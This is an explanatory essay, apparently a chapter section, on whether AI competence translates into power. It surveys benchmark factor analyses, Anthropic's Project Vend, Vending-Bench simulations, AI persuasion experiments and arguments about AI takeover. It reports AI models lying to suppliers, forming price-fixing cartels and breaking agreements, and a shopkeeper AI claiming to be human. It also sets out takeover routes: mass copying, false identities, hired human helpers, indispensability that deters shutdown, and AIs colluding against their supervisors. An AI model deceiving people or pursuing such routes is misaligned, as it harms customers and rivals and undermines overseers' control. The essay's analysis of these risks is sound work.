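Robert Sternberg has argued since the 1980s that people also have a "practical intelligence", which they use to solve everyday problems. He and his colleagues tested it by asking how people would handle realistic situations, such as a manager's problem with a subordinate. They reported that the answers helped to predict success at work and correlated only weakly with IQ. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who defends the importance of g, replied in 2003 that Sternberg had far too little evidence for these claims.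 *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites her earlier work among the evidence that g predicts job performance, education and health.

In the Swedish study of chief executives, cognitive ability helped to predict who would run a company, as Gottfredson would expect. The psychologist's interview predicted it better, which supports the other side, although many psychologists would say that the interview measured personality. Any resolution of this dispute would apply only to human brains, and developers build and train AI systems very differently.

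### One main factor in AI test scores

Researchers have looked for a similar pattern in AI by comparing models' results across benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

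So a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too. But newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone could produce a high correlation. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a trend over time, which is the same for all benchmarks, and a leftover that is unrelated to its other scores. Then, using variance as the measure of how much each part differs between models:

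correlation = trend variance / (trend variance + leftover variance)

Scores on two benchmarks can be correlated just because newer models do better on both. If this trend accounts for three times as much of the variance in each benchmark's scores as everything else does, and nothing but release date connects the two skills, the correlation will be 0.75. If a researcher compares only models from a period half as long, the trend variance falls to a quarter and the correlation falls to 0.43. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates affects its own figures in this way.

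*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analyses models from different periods separately, which removes part of the trend. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, this sum accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64 per cent. This may mean that models have begun to specialise, but the earlier group had only eight models and the later one had four.

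Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to a larger collection of benchmarks. One main component accounted for about half the variation. Models scored high on a second, smaller component, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively bad at visual questions and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. This hints that an AI model can be strong at practical work without being equally strong at mathematics, or vice versa, at least when its developer concentrates on one of them.

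*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and found a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor, but progress on one benchmark sometimes came with worse performance on another. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

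Kelly predicted trade-offs of this kind in 2017. His prediction that a mind built to do everything could not match specialised ones has proved less accurate. As Epoch AI points out, general language models later beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

These analyses compare AI models only with one another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, also includes people. The lab had noticed that most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single scale can't show both patterns, so the lab fitted four. The table gives the main results from late August 2026.

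| Scale | Typical tests | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, hard mathematics | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long pieces of work, such as software engineering | About level with a skilled generalist |
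| Older question answering | General knowledge and reading | Unknown, because nobody had tested the latest models |

The ranking fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction of a machine with uneven abilities, but the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test taker. Four of their ten runs of the analysis put the best models below the average person at fluid intelligence but close to surpassing every human group at agentic work. The researchers also warn that the science tests reward breadth of recall more than research skill.

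Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover. *ADELE technical blog* reports that one study of language models found three factors and another found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that are too narrow. The benchmarks that count most in all these analyses do not test persuasion or politics. The analyses show that academic skills mostly correlate with one another in AI systems and that practical skills correlate with them to some extent, but they provide no evidence about social skills.

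### Running a shop

Running a small business requires planning, arithmetic, bargaining and some judgement about people. In 2025, in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. It found suppliers well enough, but it lost money, and customers talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

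Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better software and shops in three cities. Weeks with losses became rare. Some of the improvement came from a simple rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, so it is hard to say how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

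Most of the remaining failures were social. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius accepted this. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage. The employees tried harder to fool Claudius than ordinary customers would have, but less hard than opponents of a takeover would.

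Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made Claudius behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius may have lacked suspicion more than social skill, and a developer might be able to change that quite quickly.

Results from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, support this suspicion. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and must deal with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers demanding refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but this figure does not come from a person playing the simulation.

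The scores have not risen steadily with each new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.8 a step back in performance but a step forward in alignment, because it had mostly given up the deception that earlier versions used to make money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices, and in other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A model's score in this game therefore depends on what it is willing to do as well as on its skill.

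The latest results come from a version in which AI systems compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran neighbouring machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 made the most money, an average of $11,182. It also broke eleven agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

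Forming a cartel takes some strategic skill, but breaking promises to its members is a bad way to keep allies. Betrayal is more attractive in a game with a fixed end. Suppose that breaking an agreement earns a firm $300 at once but then costs it $20 a week because other firms stop cooperating. The firm comes out ahead if fewer than 15 weeks remain. So a business simulation that ends after a year can reward betrayals that would ruin a politician with decades left to serve.

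### Persuading strangers

The best evidence that AI has acquired a social skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. They offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

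| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

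The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics. The coaching let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but any improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

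Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. So this kind of persuasion depends largely on knowing many things and writing quickly, which are close to academic ability, and the AI did not need deep insight into the person it was talking to.

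It could still be a source of power. A typical canvasser in one experiment had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. A thousand copies of a model could hold that many 14-minute conversations in under two and a half hours, if enough people were willing to talk to them.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the participants were volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested, and people might be more persuasive face to face.

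### Does training on code teach a machine politics?

Patel argues that developers are making AI smarter mostly by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that this has little to do with power. In his view, power comes from having the authority and trust to make many people work with you.

Whether he is right depends partly on why AI models' scores on different tests are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs all the scores, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on every ability at once. Benchmark results would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional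 at advanced mathematics. If skill at coding does not even bring exceptional skill at mathematics, it seems unlikely to bring skill at politics.

But the persuasion experiments count against Patel. Hackenburg and colleagues gave general-purpose models written instructions, without training them to persuade, and the models were more persuasive than people who had practised persuasion for years. The models may have learned to persuade from the human writing they trained on, or from developers rewarding helpful and convincing answers, and the experiments cannot show which. Either way, developers making a general assistant also produced an unusually good persuader.

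The shop supports Patel's view more. Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments in October 2025, with Anthropic models among the persuaders. Two months later, Anthropic reported that its shopkeeper had accepted an invented vote as real. Persuading strangers and noticing when they lie are both social skills, but AI systems seem to have become good at them at different rates. An AI plotting a takeover would need both, because some of the people it approached would be trying to expose it.

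Even if Patel is right that a machine learns little about politics from coding, this is only somewhat reassuring. If an AI system's skills depend on what it is trained to do, developers will produce the skills that customers pay for, and companies will pay for machines that can sell, negotiate and manage staff. Those skills have more in common with winning power than coding does.

### Holding a coalition together for years

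Researchers have tested AI systems on changing a stranger's mind in a short text conversation, bargaining with suppliers and rivals in a simulated market, and running a small shop. These tests don't show whether an AI has the skills politicians use to win and hold on to power, such as keeping allies with conflicting interests together for years, judging which subordinates are lying, and regaining people's trust after being caught in a deception.

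A short test would reveal little about such skills, because small differences take years to matter. Suppose two leaders each have twenty allies. Each month, every ally of the first leader has a 1 per cent chance of deserting, and every ally of the second has a 0.1 per cent chance. After one month, both leaders will most likely still have all twenty, so a test of that length would probably not show that the second is better at keeping allies. After five years, the first can expect to have about eleven left and the second about nineteen.

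Simulations such as Vending-Bench can cover years in hours, but the other characters are usually AI systems or simple programs, whose responses to a broken promise may be more or less forgiving than people's. A test with real people and real stakes would take as long as the coalition lasted, and AI systems that can work independently for long periods are too new to have a track record.

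## What do the two sides still dispute when they use the same meaning?

Suppose everyone uses "intelligence" to mean general competence, and developers build a machine with far more of it than any person, including political skill. Critics could no longer object that the machine would be like a professor, but they could still doubt that it would take control. Extra competence may bring little extra success, experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, people may not give the machine any authority, and its opponents may have similar machines.

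### Does more competence keep bringing more success?

The political commentator Richard Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023; the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) that returns to intelligence diminish sharply because most problems are either too easy or too hard. Being cleverer doesn't help with 5 × 5 once someone understands that the answer is 25. Working out how the United States could bring democracy to China is so hard that someone with an IQ of 160 may do no better than someone with an IQ of 120. And no amount of intelligence, in his view, would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and move to America. Hanania thinks people overrate intelligence because they are obsessed with the narrow band of tasks that some humans can do and others can't. He calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low.

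His examples use IQ, but the argument works just as well with general competence. A formula from chess ratings shows what it implies:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

In chess, the difficulty is the opponent's rating, and a draw counts as half a success.

| Ability compared with difficulty | Chance of success | Gain from 400 more points of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 below | 0.1% | 0.9 percentage points |
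| 800 below | 1% | 8 |
| 400 below | 9% | 41 |
| Equal | 50% | 41 |
| 400 above | 91% | 8 |
| 800 above | 99% | 0.9 |

Extra ability matters little at the top and bottom of the table, as Hanania says. But someone whose ability is 1,200 points below a task's difficulty could gain 400 points, notice no benefit, and wrongly conclude that ability was irrelevant. A gain of 1,600 points would raise their chance of success from 0.1 to 91 per cent. So even if people with IQs of 120 and 160 do equally badly at a task, a much more capable mind might succeed, as humans did in reaching the Moon, which was once too hard for every animal on Earth.

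Some tasks do have a ceiling that no ability can raise. At a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, every player loses an average of £2.70 per £100 staked. In blackjack, a poor player might lose £2, a player who has memorised the best strategy loses about 50p, and an expert who keeps track of the cards can win about £1. A superintelligence playing by the rules could do hardly any better than the expert, because it would not know the order of the shuffled cards either. Chess has a much higher ceiling, since grandmasters beat ordinary players nearly every time and the best programs beat grandmasters.

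Politics resembles each of these games in some way. Predicting who will govern a country in fifty years is close to roulette. Deciding when to call an election is more like blackjack, since a skilled politician can improve the odds but can't foresee a scandal or a recession. *Our work is low skill expression* compares shaping history to poker, in which a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5 per cent of the money wagered. On even-money bets, a professional with that edge wins 52.5 per cent of the time and has about a 94 per cent chance of being ahead after a thousand bets. If politics is like poker, skill gives little help to an AI that stakes everything on one coup, but an AI that makes thousands of small deals could become rich and influential.

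Chess is the better comparison when an opponent sets the difficulty. Katja Grace makes this point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022) by asking how much "headroom" different tasks have, meaning room for improvement above the human level. Noughts and crosses has none, and forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. But in a contest, extra skill remains useful as long as the opponents keep competing. A takeover is a contest, so Hanania's examples of problems with fixed difficulty understate what extra competence could do.

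According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary human beat a superintelligence. For example, a human could win at chess if the superintelligence had only its king and pawns. An AI that starts without money, votes or an army is in a similar position.

A clever player may also find a way round the rules. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon tested a wearable computer that timed a roulette ball and predicted roughly where it would land. It gave them an expected profit of 44 per cent, although its wires kept breaking. Hanania's readers made a similar objection to his argument that societies are too complex to model. Three people form 3 pairs and six form 15, so the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. Hanania had pictured the AI working its way up through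 Californian politics. His readers replied that killing people, or threatening to, is easier than governing them. A president can launch nuclear missiles without knowing anything about the relationships among the people the missiles will kill. Hanania accepted this, and wrote that complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem.

Amodei, who expects AI to transform science, also thinks that returns to intelligence diminish. He compares it to an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

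- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and people take time to answer messages.
- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light.

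Measurement errors severely limit how far ahead we can predict. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten days, and measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by only twenty.

Amodei is describing an AI that accepts the constraints humans place on it. An AI willing to break laws and harm people would have more options, though it would also face police and armies. Amodei adds that intelligence can get round many of these limits over time, for example by designing instruments that collect the missing data. In a discussion titled *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader complained that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks other factors will make the effect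 smaller than people imagine. If he has underestimated the returns to intelligence, he has probably underestimated this effect too.

Election results might eventually show who is right. Suppose two candidates have similar funds and support, but one has a much more capable AI adviser. If candidates with the better adviser won about 55 per cent of the time, and a still better adviser didn't raise that figure, Hanania would be right about elections. If they won 90 per cent of the time, politics would be more like chess than he thinks.

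### Can thinking replace experiments?

In *Thinkism*, Kelly, the technology writer quoted earlier, uses the title as a name for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them smartly enough. He says that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and contemplating all the existing scientific papers, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects that a powerful AI would speed up science, but that experiments on living things would still take days, months or years.

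Kelly makes fun of a scenario in which an AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for a tiny machine two days later. Part of this has since happened, though much more slowly. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, where experimenters often needed months or years. But thinking replaced many new experiments only because AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had already worked out over five decades.

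In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that science also needs creativity, perseverance, data and experience. Under the broad meaning, creativity and perseverance are part of intelligence, so a superintelligence would have plenty of both. Data and experience are not part of intelligence, because they have to come from the world.

Several of Hanania's readers replied that a machine could make up for this with speed. To a mind a million times faster than ours, one second would feel like more than eleven days. Another reader pointed out that a machine could run a research project on how to answer a question while someone was still asking it.

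Hanania prefers Pinker's answer, given in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that thinking faster is of limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories, a scientist who searches a thousand times faster can check every theory with only about ten more choices in the same time. Pinker adds that scientific progress depends on the quality of a search as well as its speed, and that thinking faster does not make colliders, space probes or clinical trials produce data any sooner.

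But better thinking can greatly reduce how much data a scientist needs. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds has some effect, a test takes a week, and a scientist can test mixtures. Testing the compounds one at a time could take 1,023 weeks, or almost twenty years. The scientist could instead test half of them together, discard the half without the effect, and repeat, which takes ten weeks. The scientist can even finish in one week by giving every compound a ten-digit binary number and testing ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the digits of the right compound's number.

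Good planning and parallel work have cut the time from twenty years to a week. But no plan can guarantee the answer from fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Nor can any plan finish in less time than a single test takes, which could be decades if the scientist wants to know whether a drug prevents dementia thirty years later.

Simulation might avoid some of this waiting. Programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing huge numbers of simulated games. Hanania objects that a simulated chess game is the same as a real one, whereas a simulation of the world may be wrong. The AI would have to check the simulation against reality, which requires control that it doesn't yet have. His objection holds for a simulation of a whole society, but an AI might need only a model of one company's security system, which it could test quickly and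 often.

The AI might also make discoveries from data that people have already collected. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. They had known about that part of the immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for editing. He thinks more talented researchers could make discoveries of this kind at least ten times as often. But his view is not thinkism, because the AI he imagines also designs experiments and directs the people and robots who carry them out.

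How much experiments matter to a takeover depends on the method. An AI that wanted to break into computers could practise on copies of the software and learn within seconds whether an attack worked. One that needed a new kind of weapon would have to use laboratories and factories, probably for months, and people might notice. Hanania thinks an AI's need for research institutions would at least give people more time to make AI safe.

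Drug development offers a fairly clear test of Kelly's claim that thinking can't replace experiments in medicine. About nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they turn out to be unsafe or ineffective in people. If AI systems designed drugs with very little laboratory work and most of those drugs succeeded, Kelly would be wrong about medicine. If the drugs failed about as often as before, he would be right about medicine, though not necessarily about software.

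### Does an AI need other people to give it power?

Patel argues that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. The cleverest planner wins at Go or Diplomacy because those games are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Patel says Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Someone with the same brain who held no office would have to persuade people one at a time.

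Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly distinguish an AI's capability from its power in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They deny that greater capability automatically brings greater power. Kalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that they therefore think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. A very capable system would still have little power if it could not spend money, sign contracts or control equipment without a person's approval.

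Grace explains how AI systems could remain weak even if they were cleverer than people. They might have no property, vote or legal rights, and their owners would receive the money they earned. People would also have good reason not to trust them, because nobody understands their values well enough to predict what they will do. A company might therefore prefer a slightly less able human for any job where trust matters.

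The main reply is that people will choose to give AI systems authority because doing so is useful. In a comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, a reader lists skills that companies will want AI systems to learn, including strategic planning, cybersecurity, running large organisations and getting people to do things. The reader thinks running a multinational corporation is much more similar to taking control of humanity than playing chess is to holding true beliefs about the subjects of conspiracy theories. Even Narayanan may expect something like this. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets him as predicting that AI will take over most of Tim Cook's decision-making at Apple, but raises the worry that this misunderstands him.

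Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a company can take back authority it has delegated. Whether it can depends on how much it has delegated. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 payments a day and one employee can check 40, so the company would need 250 employees to check them all. If it still employs those people, it can switch the AI off tomorrow. If it dismissed them years ago, switching the AI off would stop the company's payments, so the managers might put up with a lot of suspicious behaviour before doing it. One of Hanania's readers expects AI to become indispensable in this way, through profit and competition, without needing to be very smart.

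An AI might also get authority by persuading or deceiving people. Grace imagines AI systems that have no rights or money but speak very persuasively and make moving claims to be an oppressed minority. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments in which AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers count only slightly against this prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

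People might not even know they were trusting a machine. A reader whom Hanania quotes points to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire without anyone seeing his face. An AI could similarly earn money under a false name and hire people online to do physical work. A false identity is a poor basis for the kind of authority Patel means, since nobody can become president without appearing in public, but the money would still be enough to rent computers or pay for a laboratory.

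Patel is therefore right that an AI needs more than cleverness to become powerful, but this protects people only if they are careful about what authority they give it. How they respond after an AI abuses its authority would be good evidence of whether they are. If companies and governments usually withdrew the authority within days, and could carry on without the AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions would look justified. If most of them apologised, added a rule and left the AI in charge because their competitors were using one, the proponents' fears would look more reasonable.

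### One machine against humanity, or many machines among us?

Grace thinks the common story of takeover, in which one AI outwits everyone, confuses what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the famously clever mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann should not be expected to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people working together.

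Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, avoids this objection in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022). He argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a human, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and a copy needs 10^14 operations a second, then:

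10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 317 million years

That is enough for 317 million copies to work for a year each. They could earn money, do research, pay or deceive human helpers, and get more computers. Karnofsky concludes that a hostile population of this size, with human-like skills, would threaten civilisation.

His argument doesn't depend on any claim about returns to intelligence above the human level, so Hanania's objection mostly doesn't apply to it. Amodei also relies partly on numbers when he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses, though he makes each of them more capable than any human. Grace agrees that numbers matter. She thinks AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if their combined capability were only slightly greater than von Neumann's, but probably could if it equalled that of a million human civilisations.

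Having enough workers does not remove the need for experiments and factories. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, a million copies of an AI working at a hundred times human speed could do that much thinking in about a day. They would still have to wait for people to build the factories to enrich the uranium.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the copies wanting the same thing. Grace points out that much of the new mental work may go to the tasks people intended, and only a small part, if any, to gaining power for AI. If 1 per cent of 300 million copies were plotting, there would be 3 million plotters, but for each one there would be 99 other copies that might report it. Copies of a single model would probably not divide in this way, because they would have the same training and aims. If one had a reason to plot, most of the others would have it too.

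Many companies will own AI systems, and so will the people trying to prevent a takeover. Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, argues that this makes chess a misleading comparison, because a human chess player has to play without help, while humanity can use all its tools, including AI. An AI could be far more capable than a person working alone but only slightly more capable than a person with an AI assistant.

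Grace describes some advantages that an independent AI might keep over people with AI assistants. An equally good assistant might not exist. An independent AI would also know the final goal at every stage of its work, while an assistant that does one part may not. Using one's own mind is also quicker than using a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic has an advantage over someone with a calculator when comparing prices in a shop, but not when choosing a mortgage. People with AI assistants might therefore keep up in a slow contest, such as designing a new vaccine, but fall behind in a fast one, such as defending a computer network. They would be even worse off if their assistants were secretly on the other side.

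Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world. He compares them to Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but a country with many people like him could build a global empire. One of Patel's readers replied that this should not reassure anyone. Humans on the savannah are weak alone and strong in large groups, but a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and share its memories. It may also need less trust from people, if its copies can do the work that a politician needs supporters to do.

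Large companies are the closest existing example of such groups. Grace rewrites the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still applies. Corporations pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual, and don't share all of humanity's values, yet most people don't expect them to wipe us out. She concludes that proponents have to explain what makes AI different. One plausible answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or go on strike. A company that killed its customers would also lose its income. A firm run entirely by AI would have no employees who could refuse orders, but it would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until robots could provide them.

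Whether rivalry between AI systems protects people depends on whether the systems would cooperate against us. In the vending simulation, models from three companies agreed to fix prices and then broke their agreements, which suggests that they can cooperate but not very reliably. Developers could test this more directly by having one company's model supervise another's and offering both a benefit for breaking the rules together. If the supervisors nearly always reported the offer, a world with many AI systems would be much harder for any of them to take over. If they often accepted it, the systems people had relied on for protection might work against them.
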